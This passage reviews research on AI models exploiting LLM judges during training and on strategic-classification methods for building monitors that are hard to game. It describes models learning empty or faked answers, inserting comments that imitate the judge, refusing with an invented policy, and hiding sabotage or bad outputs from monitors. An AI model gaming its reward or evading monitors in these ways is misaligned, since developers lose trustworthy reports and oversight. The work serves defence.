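Suppose a model writes 256 answers per training step. A flaw that appears in 4% of them and that the judge misses half the time is rewarded about five times per step. A flaw that the judge misses 90% of the time but that appears in 0.5% of answers is rewarded about once. The model will probably learn the first flaw sooner, although an audit of the judge alone would rank the second as more serious.

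Lyu and colleagues tested this in 36 runs with seven judges. They looked for fourteen kinds of empty answer to maths problems, such as a bare assertion that the answer is correct. In twelve runs, one of these kinds took hold, and each time it was the kind with the highest exposure. The judge passed that kind most often in only six of the twelve. Exposure predicts only which kind takes hold first. In several runs, the model later switched to a kind that the judge passed more often.

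The researchers planted such answers in an earlier stage of training because the model almost never wrote them by itself (19 times in 174,760 attempts), which makes the experiment artificial in an important respect. In the runs without planted answers, the model picked up none of the flaws.

Every takeover happened on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. If the judge passes a share q of the eight, a passing answer receives a weight of

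√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

At the start of training, the more easily fooled judges passed about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones, which gives weights of about 1.9 and 0.7. An empty answer that passes therefore gets much more weight on a hard problem, where the model rarely succeeds honestly.

The damage also depends on the quality of the outputs that trigger the judge's error. When Egashira and colleagues' checker passed any output containing the trigger word "Certainly", the models opened with the word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, so their accuracy levelled off below what it could have reached. When the trigger was "python", the models wrote fake program code with an invented result, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The researchers suggest checking, before training, whether outputs with the trigger are better or worse than the model's average. Accuracy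 collapsed when a common trigger appeared in worse outputs and plateaued when it appeared in better ones.

### Checks before training

To check for patterned false alarms before training, Yue and Vance recommend collecting answers from the untrained model that are very likely to be correct, running the judge on them, and counting the rejections by kind of question. If the judge rejects most of these answers for one kind of question, the trained model will probably stop answering that kind. The check works without an answer key, since answers that the model gave in at least 31 of 32 attempts were right about 90% of the time. Counting the judge's rejections of those answers ranked the kinds of question in almost the same order as counting its rejections of answers known to be correct.

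The researchers tried the check on questions of the form "In what country is X?". At their strictest setting, the judges rejected 62% of the correct training answers that Llama was sure of. On new questions of this form, models trained with these judges refused 83% of such answers, compared with 42% for models trained with equally strict random rejections and 3% for models trained with the answer key.

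The check works only if the developer sorts the questions into the right kinds. Among ten kinds, questions about capitals had the fewest rejections, 18%, because most of them concerned familiar countries. Yet on new capital questions, mostly about obscure or former places, the models refused 87% of the answers they had been sure of. Counting rejections would have exposed the problem only if the developer had separated familiar countries from the rest. With a more lenient threshold, there were too few refusals to rank the kinds this way.

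Yue and Vance also tested a grader that can't pass on a judge's patterns because it doesn't use one. It rewards the answer that the untrained model gives in at least 20 of 32 attempts, and if no answer reaches 20, it rewards only "I don't know". On average, models trained this way scored within 0.2 points of models trained with the answer key. They refused to answer about a tenth of the questions on former-state capitals. The method did worse for one model on one set of questions, where the model was overconfident. Finding the right cut-off there required some questions with known answers.

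For misses, Lyu and colleagues' exposure score offers a similar check, but it covers only flaws that the developer has thought of listing.

### How fast and how far a model exploits a frozen judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured how misses accumulate during training. Wang trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school maths problems, with the only reward coming from a judge that stayed fixed while the model trained. He tested twelve pairings of model and judge, using judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge read a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and said yes or no without reasoning first.

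Judges start with different miss rates, so Wang compared them by a fooled fraction,

h = (m − m₀) / (1 − m₀),

where m₀ is the miss rate before training and m is the rate at a given moment. It is 0 when the judge misses as much as at the start and 1 when it passes every wrong answer. In one pairing, the miss rate rose from 26.5% to about 86%, which gives a fooled fraction of about 0.81.

The onset is the step at which the fooled fraction reaches 0.5 and stays there for a second measurement. The plateau is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150. Onsets ranged from about 19 steps to about 190, and plateaus from 0.37 to 0.99. Even the judge that held up best was passing roughly half of all wrong answers by then.

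The models' average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any pairing, and it fell under weaker judges. When Wang rewarded the correct answers instead, the larger model improved by about 5 points, so the judge was the reason that model had gained so little. The smaller model showed no clear improvement with either reward.

The wrong answers that passed looked ordinary. For example, one solution set up a problem correctly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. The judges also accepted more of the models' answers to new problems, with acceptance rising from 57% to 91% in one pairing. These misses spread much further than the 9% that Yue and Vance found for wrong trivia answers, probably for two reasons. A worked solution has a style that a model can reuse on any problem, while an answer of a few words has almost none. Wang also used no penalty to keep the models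 close to their starting point.

### Capability gap or judge quality

Researchers offer two accounts of what makes a judge easy to exploit. Under the capability-gap account, a judge fails when the model is more capable than the judge. Under the judge-quality account, exploitability depends on how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the model's ability.

The gap account draws on Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch or control the other, the Houdini. They gave each model a rating for each role on the Elo scale used in chess. If the ratings are G for the Guard and H for the Houdini, the Guard wins with probability

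1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues modelled each rating as rising linearly with a model's general ability, between a floor and a ceiling.

The outcome depends only on the gap in general ability if both ratings rise at the same rate, but in the games they rose at different rates. When the Houdini hid flaws in computer code, its rating rose steeply with ability and the Guard's hardly rose. When the Guard judged a debate, its rating rose with ability while the debaters' stayed flat, so the formula depends only on the judge's ability, which fits the judge-quality account. The study that inspired the gap account therefore supports it in some games and not in others. No model in these games trained against an overseer, so the results do not show how quickly a model would learn a judge's errors in training.

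In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) apply the gap account to training by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge supplies the reward. They state that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model. As evidence, they report that a model exploited its judge faster when they prevented the judge from reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words. But these limits made the judge worse as well as widening the gap, so the result fits both accounts.

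To separate the effect of judge quality from that of the judge's advantage over its model, Wang compared pairings in which the better judge had the smaller advantage. He measured quality by AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. He measured the advantage by the gap, which combines AUC with the model's own accuracy and is larger when the judge's advantage is larger.

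| Model and judge | Gap in the judge's favour | AUC | Onset (steps) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B model, 3B judge | 2.40 | 0.84 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B model, 7B judge | 1.49 | 0.87 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B model, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 0.74 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B model, 3B judge | 0.99 | 0.81 | 37 | 0.65 |

The 0.5B model fooled the 3B judge three and a half times sooner, and more thoroughly, than the 1.5B model fooled the 7B judge. If the gap between judge and model determined how long a judge held out, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge. The comparison in the last two rows points the same way, and in both comparisons the judge with the higher AUC did better.

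Across all twelve pairings, plateaus were lower where AUC was higher (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between plateau and gap was −0.30, with an interval that includes zero. This is fair evidence that better judges limit how far exploitation goes. It does not rule out an effect of the gap, because Wang calculated the gap partly from AUC, used only two models, and had too few pairings to tell whether the two correlations differ. For onset, neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

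A judge's AUC also depends on the model whose answers it judges. All four judges that Wang paired with both models had a lower AUC on the larger model's answers. A more capable model may therefore lower a judge's AUC by making mistakes that are harder to spot, which is close to what the gap account predicts.

Wang's design hardly tested a judge weaker than its model, which is the case that worries Kenton and colleagues. Only one judge was smaller than the model, and it solved the problems about as well (58.5% against 61%). Its results showed no sign of a gap effect, but the judge Wang compared it with was already passing almost every wrong answer, so the smaller judge could hardly have done worse.

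General accuracy is also an unreliable measure of a judge's quality. Lyu and colleagues tested one judge alongside a version that its makers had trained further to check answers. The further-trained version was more accurate on ordinary answers, 98% against 93%, but the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one. The further-trained version passed more of the particular empty answers that the model was producing. Judge size is unreliable too. Larger judges did better within each model family in Wang's experiments, but judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

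Other experiments show that a judge can fail with no gap against it:

- Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models against their own judgments of maths answers, with their reasoning suppressed. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%.
- Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an 8B model against a 4B judge that reasons before it scores. The model learned to refuse requests by citing a usage policy that it had invented, and then to praise its own refusal. This also earned high scores from a judge with 120 billion parameters, which had taught the small judge how to grade.

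The 8B model was far less capable than the 120B judge. It had learned the trick by training against a smaller judge, and the larger judge had the same weaknesses.

The idea that judge size matters predates language-model judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied reward models, which learn to predict the score that people or a better judge would give. As a model was trained against a reward model, the predicted score kept rising while the true score rose and then fell. Wang notes that this effect was weaker with larger reward models, and that a 6B trained model over-optimised about as much as a 1.2B one. That fits the judge-quality account, although Gao and colleagues reported that other internal findings contradicted the result for the trained model's size.

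### Evidence from larger models

Most of these experiments used small models. Wang and Lyu and colleagues trained models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Yue and Vance, Liu and colleagues, and Egashira and colleagues trained models with at most 8 billion. Such models may lack the skill to find subtler flaws in a judge, and may sort questions into cruder categories than a larger model would.

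Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a smaller, less capable frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used problems at the level of a mathematics competition for strong school students. The model started slightly below the judge's own score of about 66% and soon passed it. Its accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at about 73% and then fell, while its reward on the same problems kept rising.

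The model learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did so in about 90% of its answers. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. An inserted comment can be used on any problem, so it is the kind of patterned error that small models also carry over to new questions.

Kenton and colleagues did not test whether a model of this size also learns which kinds of question draw false alarms from a judge. Yue and Vance's evidence that a model learns this comes from short factual answers. When they tried a task in which a model learns which requests to refuse, the judges' false alarms did not cluster by kind of request, so the model had no pattern to learn.

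## Setting the threshold and choosing evidence that is costly to fake

A developer who expects a model to exploit a monitor's errors can make the monitor stricter in advance or base its verdicts on evidence that is hard to fake. Both approaches require an estimate of how hard it is for the model to change its outputs.

### The best rule after everyone has responded

In the school example, let Δ(x) be the best response to the published rule f for a family that starts at x, and let h(x) be the truth about the family before it moved. The rule's accuracy after the response is the probability that

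h(x) = f(Δ(x)).

Hardt and colleagues use "strategic maximum" to mean the highest accuracy that any rule can reach. It is hard to find in general because every change to the rule f also changes the response Δ.

The search becomes much easier when costs are separable. In the simplest case, each state x has a price g(x) that does not depend on where a family started. Moving from x to y then costs g(y) − g(x), or nothing if y is cheaper. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books.

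Acceptance is worth 2, so a family passes if it can reach the cheapest accepted state for less than 2. Whatever rule the school publishes, the families who pass are those whose starting price is above some cut-off, so the school only has to choose that cut-off. If a book costs 0.01 and the school wants to admit families that own more than 100, it should ask for 300, because those families can buy the books they lack for less than 2.

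This also means that two families whose starting states have the same price will get the same verdict under every rule, however different their children are. Once families have responded to the rule, the school can sort them only by what is expensive to acquire, so the rule is accurate only if that expense correlates with what the school wants to know.

Because the choice is so simple, Hardt and colleagues' learning algorithm comes close to the strategic maximum from a moderate number of labelled examples, even when the truth h is computationally hard to learn. They extend the method to cost functions that are the minimum of k separable functions, as when there are k routes to acceptance, each with its own cost function, but the running time grows exponentially with k. For general cost functions, they prove that even approximating the strategic maximum closely is NP-hard. *On the Computational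 Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to local optima, which are rules that no small change would improve. It shows that no algorithm can find one in polynomial time unless a whole family of local-search problems can also be solved in polynomial time (P = PLS). These worst-case results rule out an efficient general method for finding the best monitor, but a developer may still find a good one for a particular task.

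Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their cost function roughly reflected the revenue a spammer loses by changing a message. Removing a link to malware, for example, is costly because the message exists to spread the link. When they deliberately let the amount of gaming differ from what their model predicted, their classifier still beat a standard one, even with only a small amount of gaming.

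### A worked threshold

Suppose true scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an output is good if its true score is at least 0.6. Suppose also that the model gets a net benefit from raising any output's measured score by up to 0.2 without improving the output.

With a threshold of 0.6, every output with a true score of at least 0.4 can pass. Outputs between 0.4 and 0.6 are bad, so the monitor wrongly passes 20% of all outputs, or a third of the bad ones. With a threshold of 0.8, only outputs with a true score of at least 0.6 can pass, so the monitor passes no bad ones.

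The stricter threshold avoids false alarms only if the model also raises the scores of its good outputs. A good output with a true score of 0.7 now needs a boost of 0.1 to pass. If the model doesn't raise these scores, the monitor rejects every good output with a true score between 0.6 and 0.8, which is half of the good outputs and 20% of all outputs.

If the model adjusts only its bad outputs, a stricter threshold doesn't reduce the total number of errors. At a threshold t between 0.6 and 0.8, misses make up 0.8 − t of all outputs and false alarms make up t − 0.6, so the two total 20%. A threshold of 0.7, for example, gives 10% of each. The best threshold then depends on which error does more harm. If the model also adjusts half of its good outputs, a threshold of 0.8 gives the fewest errors, with no misses and 10% false alarms.

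A larger possible boost calls for a higher threshold, but the threshold can't go above 1. The table assumes that the model adjusts good and bad outputs alike.

| Possible boost | Threshold | Bad outputs passed, as a share of all outputs | Share of passed outputs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 10% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 40% | 50% |
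| 1.0 | 1.0 | 60% | 40% |

Once the model can raise scores by 1, even an output with a true score of 0 can reach the top of the scale. Everything then passes at any threshold, and 40% of what passes is good, the same share as among all outputs. The developer therefore learns nothing from the monitor's verdict.

Differences in how much models can game their scores cause trouble well before that point. Suppose half of the outputs come from a model that can raise its scores by 0.4 and half from a model that never adjusts them. The average boost is still 0.2, but a threshold of 0.8 now produces 10% misses, all from the model that games its scores, and 10% false alarms, all from the other model. Misses and false alarms add up to 20% at every threshold between 0.6 and 1. A stricter threshold can cancel a uniform rise in scores, but not differences in how much they rise. To reduce those differences,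 the developer has to change what the score is based on.

### Measuring the cost of gaming in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured how hard it was for people to fake various behaviours, built rules that accounted for that difficulty, and tested the rules with real money.

They modelled the experiment on Kenyan lending apps, which set a customer's credit limit based on how the customer uses their phone. Customers have reason to game these apps. In one case the researchers cite, a fraudster spent months studying a lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what an app inferred about them.

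Working with the Busara Center in Nairobi, they installed the app on the phones of 1,557 adults. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts, battery level and location. Participants received 100 Kenyan shillings a week (about one US dollar) for uploading their data. They could also earn up to 250 shillings, and later up to 1,000, in a weekly challenge.

In some weeks, the challenge paid participants a flat amount whatever they did, which showed how they behaved without an incentive. In other weeks, it paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random, so they could attribute an average change in behaviour to the payment.

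The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by d units costs cd²/2. If each unit earns β, the most profitable change is d = β/c, so they could estimate c from the rate they paid and the change they observed. They did this for about 60 behaviours. The last column below gives the change the formula predicts in a typical week for a payment of one cent per action.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost c | Extra actions at one cent each |
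|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Receiving texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were easier to fake than calls, and behaviour that depended on other people was generally harder to fake. Patterns such as day-to-day variation in texting were harder still. Faking was also twice as easy for a participant at the 90th percentile of ability as for one at the 10th.

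### How the strategy-robust rule changes the weights

Both rules in the experiment predicted a characteristic, such as income, from a weighted sum of behaviours. The standard rule used LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops weak predictors, and took its weights from behaviour recorded when nothing depended on it. The strategy-robust rule took its weights from behaviour as it would be once people responded. For a single behaviour x with weight β, it minimises the average of

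(target − α − β(x + β/c))².

The term β/c is the change in behaviour that the weight causes. If everyone changed by the same amount, a lower constant α would cancel the effect, just as a higher threshold does in the worked example. But people differ in c, so a large weight on a behaviour that is easy to change makes the score depend partly on how well people can game it. The method therefore shrinks such weights, even though the rule then fits the original data less well.

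For income, the two rules paid the following amounts, in cents:

| Behaviour | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |
| Each call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |

The weight on sending texts fell by 73% and the weight on making calls by 13%. The method keeps some weight on easily faked behaviours because they still carry information. Björkegren and colleagues simulated the simpler policy of excluding the most easily faked behaviours. It made rules harder to game but sometimes less accurate, because it also removed useful predictors.

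The method can increase the weight on a behaviour even when it is easy to change. If the people a rule is meant to reward can change the behaviour more easily than others can, the change is evidence in their favour. Evidence is therefore useful when it is harder to produce for those who should fail than for those who should pass.

### Results with and without disclosure

In the final weeks, the app offered to pay participants for appearing to have a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two rules and randomly chose whether to disclose it. Participants who saw the rule also got a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn.

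The table combines all the characteristics tested. The error is the root mean squared difference between what a person received and what they should have received given their actual characteristic.

| Condition | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to game | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The strategy-robust rule was slightly worse on ungamed behaviour, but when participants knew the rule, its error was 11% lower than the standard rule's (p = 0.021). When the rule was hidden, the difference was 2% and could be due to chance (p = 0.089). For income alone, the difference when participants knew the rule was 5%, but there were too few observations to distinguish it from chance.

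Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. When the strategy-robust rule was disclosed, its error was 9.3% higher than that of the hidden standard rule and 11% higher than its own error when hidden.

Hidden rules were harder to game because participants often guessed wrong. When they did not know the rule, only 39% of the measured changes in behaviour were in the rewarded direction, compared with 75% when they knew it.

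In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report the same combined errors, then recheck them without the participants who had earlier earned money for one of the behaviours in the rule they later faced. Including those participants might have made the rule look better than it was. Without them, the strategy-robust rule's error under disclosure was still 12% lower.

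The test favoured the method in one respect, because the researchers chose characteristics partly for whether the two rules differed enough on them, which they acknowledge tends to select cases sensitive to gaming. Phone use also predicted the characteristics poorly. It explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have been only slightly less accurate than the standard rule was before anyone gamed it. The experiment is better evidence that the method limits the damage from gaming than that it produces an accurate rule.

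### How precise the cost estimates must be

Rough estimates of how costly each behaviour is to fake may be enough. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviours. The costs implied by these guesses correlated only weakly (0.30) with the measured costs. But in simulations of the disclosed income rule, using the guessed costs reduced the error from $3.88 to $3.64, and using the measured costs reduced it only slightly more, to $3.59. For the intelligence rule, neither set of costs made much difference.

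*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, simulated a designer who assumed faking cost twice as much as it did and ignored links between behaviours. The squared error was 10.8, compared with 1.9 with the right costs and 3,961 for an ordinary regression that ignored gaming. The researchers chose the simulation to show how badly ordinary methods can fail, so these figures exaggerate the usual benefit of accounting for gaming.

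The cost model was better at ranking rules than at predicting their errors. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, but the actual error was $4.64. For the strategy-robust rule, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works mainly by avoiding weights that encourage gaming, and less by forecasting how much gaming will occur.

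### What plays the part of cost for an AI model

Applying these ideas to AI monitors is an untested analogy. A model doesn't spend money to change its outputs, but at least three things could play the same role.

A model that games its judge can lose task reward. If a coding model's reward depends on both a judge's score and a set of tests, code that gets a high score from the judge but fails the tests loses reward. The model loses less by gaming the judge when the judge's score is the only reward, as it was in Wang's experiments.

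A trick for faking evidence is also harder to discover when it is far from the starting model's usual behavior, because training reinforces only what the model already sometimes produces. One way to measure this distance is the natural logarithm of the trick's rarity, which is 4.6 for a trick that appears in one answer in 100 and 9.2 for one that appears in one answer in 10,000. A penalty on drift from the starting model lowers the reward directly as this distance grows. Without such a penalty, the difficulty is mostly in discovering the trick. Once the model has learned it, reusing it is easy, whereas the Kenyan participants had to send the extra texts again every week.

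Disguising misbehavior can also make a model worse at it. Most of the models that Li, Phuong and Siegel told to underperform in secret became worse at underperforming when they tried to hide it from a monitor. The drop in success measures how much the disguise hindered them, and it may be smaller for more capable models.

A developer could estimate how hard it is to fake each kind of evidence, much as the Kenya study did. Suppose a judge's scores seem to depend on an answer's length, number of citations and tone. The developer would train copies of the model with a small reward for one of these features at a time, at several randomly chosen rates, then check against ground truth whether the answers had improved. If a small reward doubles the number of citations while accuracy stays flat, citations are easy to fake and should count for little. If a feature increases only when accuracy does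 too, it can safely count for more. The developer should discard the copies afterwards, because the test trains them to game the judge.

Some kinds of evidence are probably much harder to fake than others. A model can sound confident whether its answer is right or wrong. Passing thorough tests that it hasn't seen is much harder without solving the task, and a log that it cannot alter is harder still to fake. Wang's example of a solution that adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 suggests how this could guide a judge's design. The model could easily copy the look of a worked solution, but a judge that redid the sum would have caught the error.

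### The burden on honest outputs

Requiring evidence that is hard to fake burdens good outputs as well as bad ones. A model that must supply tests and sources for every answer uses more computing time and may have to leave useful answers out. A monitor's error rate doesn't measure this burden. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, everyone was equally good at gaming the rule, so gaming left its accuracy unchanged, but people still spent effort on it. A designer who cares about that effort can subtract it from the rule's value when choosing the weights.

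Whether good outputs adjust to a strict threshold probably depends on how the developer uses the monitor. In training, the reward pushes both good and bad outputs towards higher scores, and a threshold of 0.8 works well for this case in the worked example. After release, a model that hides misconduct needs to adjust only its bad outputs. Its ordinary work doesn't adjust, so a stricter threshold lets fewer bad outputs through but flags more good ones by mistake.

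Even in training, a model cannot adjust some good outputs, such as the names of capitals that Yue and Vance's models learned to withhold. Evidence that good work already provides, such as code that runs correctly, avoids much of this burden.

### Which assumptions fail for AI models

According to Podimata, work on strategic classification generally assumes that the designer knows the agents' cost function and lacks only their starting points. A few papers drop this assumption in restricted settings. For a language model, the cost function is unknown and probably changes with each new version. Cost estimates from one model may be much too high for its successor, and a monitor that relied on them would be too lenient. The Kenya method allowed for differences between people, but two generations of models may differ much more.

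The Kenya rules also used at most three behaviours each, partly so that participants could read them on a small screen. A language-model judge has no such limit, and its score can depend on any property of a text, including ones nobody has thought to measure. The researchers also treated the difficulty of changing each behaviour as independent of the others, because their data were too noisy to estimate the links. In a language model, a single change in behaviour can alter tone, length and reasoning together, so measuring the difficulty one feature at a time may mislead.

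Theorists usually assume that agents know the rule and make their best response at once. Podimata calls full knowledge far from reality but useful for studying the worst case. A developer can move further from that case by hiding the monitor or choosing it at random. A model in training responds gradually, over tens or hundreds of steps. A threshold that suits the fully adapted model will be too strict at the start, when the model has not yet learned to get many of its good outputs past it, and the false alarms in that period can affect what the model learns.

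The basic model also assumes that the monitored model's response changes the verdict but not whether the output is good. This assumption fails when training improves the outputs. In the worked example, if scores rise by 0.2 because the outputs have improved, those that originally scored 0.4 or higher are now good, and the original threshold of 0.6 is still right. The developer cannot tell from the scores alone whether the outputs have improved, so they need to check the ground truth before deciding how much of a rise to discount.

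## Hiding the monitor or choosing it at random

The calculations so far assume that the model knows the rule it faces. A developer can publish a rule and make it strict enough to compensate for gaming. Alternatively, the developer can keep a fixed rule secret, or publish several rules and draw one at random for each output. Hiding the rule made it harder to game in the Kenyan experiment, but secrecy makes a rule less accurate in other settings.

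### How secrecy can backfire

In the worked threshold example, true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cut-off for a good output is 0.6, and the model can boost a score by 0.2. A published threshold of 0.8 produces no errors if the model inflates good and bad outputs alike.

Now suppose the developer hides the threshold and the model guesses 0.75. The model raises outputs that start between 0.55 and 0.75 to exactly 0.75, and leaves those between 0.75 and 0.8 alone because they already meet its guess. The monitor rejects them all. The guess is wrong for only 5% of scores, but it causes false alarms on 20% of outputs. Guessing too high does less harm. If the model guesses 0.85, the only good outputs rejected are those between 0.6 and 0.65, which it doesn't try to raise, so false alarms make up 5% of outputs.

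Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the extra error from secrecy the price of opacity. If f is the rule and g is what the agents believe the rule to be, the price is

err(f, g) − err(f, f).

The first term is the error rate when agents respond to their belief, and the second is the error rate when they respond to the actual rule.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding a rule, rather than publishing it, can only turn passes into fails. The "price of opacity" is therefore the share of agents who are good and lose their pass, minus the share who are bad and lose theirs. It is negative when more bad agents than good ones lose their pass.

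Every bad agent who passes the published rule is one of that rule's errors, so the bad agents who lose a pass under secrecy cannot make up a larger share of all agents than the rule's error rate. Secrecy therefore reduces accuracy if the share of verdicts it changes is more than twice that error rate. With an error rate of 3%, for example, secrecy reduces accuracy if it changes more than 6% of verdicts.

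In one simulation, Ghalme and colleagues gave each agent a sample of the hidden rule's past decisions. Half of the agents were qualified. With very small samples, the price of opacity was about 0.5, so the rule rejected nearly every qualified agent. With samples of about 100, it was still 0.3, although the agents' estimates of the rule were almost perfect. Agents move to where they believe the boundary is, so a tiny error can leave many of them just short of it.

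Hiding the decision rule increased error by less in a simulation based on 20,222 loan applications to the lending platform Prosper. The increase was about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions and about 4 when each had seen 4,096. Many well-informed applicants changed their applications in the right direction but not by enough.

The Kenyan result probably differs because the rules there had no pass mark. A participant who misjudged the rule slightly received a slightly different payment, whereas an applicant who falls just short of a pass mark gets nothing.

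Hiding how an AI monitor works adds few false alarms if ordinary good work passes without adapting to it. But if a judge requires a source for every claim and the model hasn't been told, the judge will reject much honest work. A developer therefore has reason to publish what good work must contain while hiding how the monitor detects bad work.

### Agents who respond to past rules

Agents who cannot see the current rule may assume that it resembles earlier ones. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models agents who respond to a weighted average of past rules. Each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it, where γ is between 0 and 1. The rule's owner changes it in response to mistakes.

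In this model, secrecy can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9, because agents adapt to new rules with a delay. With γ at 0.9 and a long history, a new rule must be in use for seven rounds before it outweighs all the earlier ones, since 1 − 0.9⁷ is about 0.52. Until then, agents may keep adapting to rules that no longer apply, and even a perfect new rule will misjudge those that do.

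Secrecy can also deprive the owner of information. An agent who knows that the current rule rejects every set of features it could adopt has no reason to change its features, so the owner sees the true ones. An agent who doesn't know this may change them anyway. If k kinds of agent can all make themselves look the same, the owner may not be able to tell which kind it has wrongly rejected, and its mistakes can increase by a factor of about k.

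These are worst-case results, because Shao and colleagues let an adversary choose the order in which agents arrive. Their lower bounds apply to owners who do not randomise. The delay also arises only when the rule changes. If the owner keeps one rule, the agents' average converges on it, so secrecy makes no lasting difference.

### Revealing part of the rule

An owner can also reveal partial information about the rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), the owner announces a set of rules that includes the one in use. The agents share initial beliefs about how likely each rule is to be in use. They discard the rules outside the set and choose the move with the best expected payoff.

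In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, an agent gains 1 by passing and loses d by raising its score by d. The passing threshold is 0.5, but agents initially believe there is a 20% chance that it is 0.1, a 10% chance that it is 0.5 and a 70% chance that it is 0.7. The table shows what a bad agent with a score of 0 and a good agent with a score of 0.4 will do.

| Announcement | Bad agent | Good agent |
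|---|---|---|
| None | Moves to 0.7 and passes | Moves to 0.7 and passes |
| The threshold is 0.5 | Moves to 0.5 and passes | Moves to 0.5 and passes |
| The threshold is 0.1 or 0.5 | Moves to 0.1 and fails | Moves to 0.5 and passes |

After the last announcement, the agents think a threshold of 0.1 is twice as likely as one of 0.5. The bad agent would rather spend 0.1 in effort for a two-thirds chance of passing than spend 0.5 to be certain of passing. The good agent already meets the 0.1 threshold and needs to spend only another 0.1 in effort to be certain of passing.

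For threshold rules, Cohen and colleagues prove that keeping the rule secret never produces more misses than publishing it, and that publishing it minimises false alarms. This agrees with Ghalme and colleagues' finding that cases that would pass under a published rule can fail under a secret one. A developer who worries mainly about misses therefore has more reason to keep the rule secret.

To choose the best partial announcement, the owner must know what the agents believe, and even then the problem can be NP-hard. Developers may know little about a model's beliefs, which can be as mistaken as those of the agents METR investigated.

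*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) assumes much more cautious agents. The owner again announces a set of possible rules, called an ambiguity set, but an agent moves only if it can satisfy every rule in the set. In the paper's example, a firm says its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. A cautious candidate must prepare for both, which is easiest for those already strong in both.

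The rules that the owner announces but never uses act as decoys. On an artificial dataset, accuracy was 88.4% with no decoys, 94.5% with one and 99.2% with two. More decoys are not always better, because they also discourage good agents who need to adapt. The owner must design the decoys together with the rule. In a test on US employment data, adding ambiguity to a finished rule eventually reduced its accuracy to about 50%, no better than chance.

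The assumption of extreme caution doesn't fit a model in training well, because a trick that works half the time can still raise the model's average reward. It may fit a deployed model that expects developers to shut it down or retrain it the first time they catch it.

### Drawing one of two monitors

Suppose a model gains 1 if a bad output passes. Monitors A and B each catch the output unless the model disguises it. Each disguise works against only one monitor and reduces the model's gain by 0.7, so fooling both reduces it by 1.4. If the model knows it will face A, it can use the disguise that works against A and gain 0.3 overall.

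Now the developer tells the model about both monitors and tosses a fair coin to choose between them after the model has finished the output. Fooling one monitor works half the time, for an average return of 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. Fooling both gives a return of 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. The model does best by not disguising the output, so either monitor will catch it.

This result depends on the costs, as the following variations show.

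| Case | Cost to fool one | Cost to fool both | Best response to a known monitor | Best response to a fair draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.7 | 1.4 | Fool it, gain 0.3 | Do nothing |
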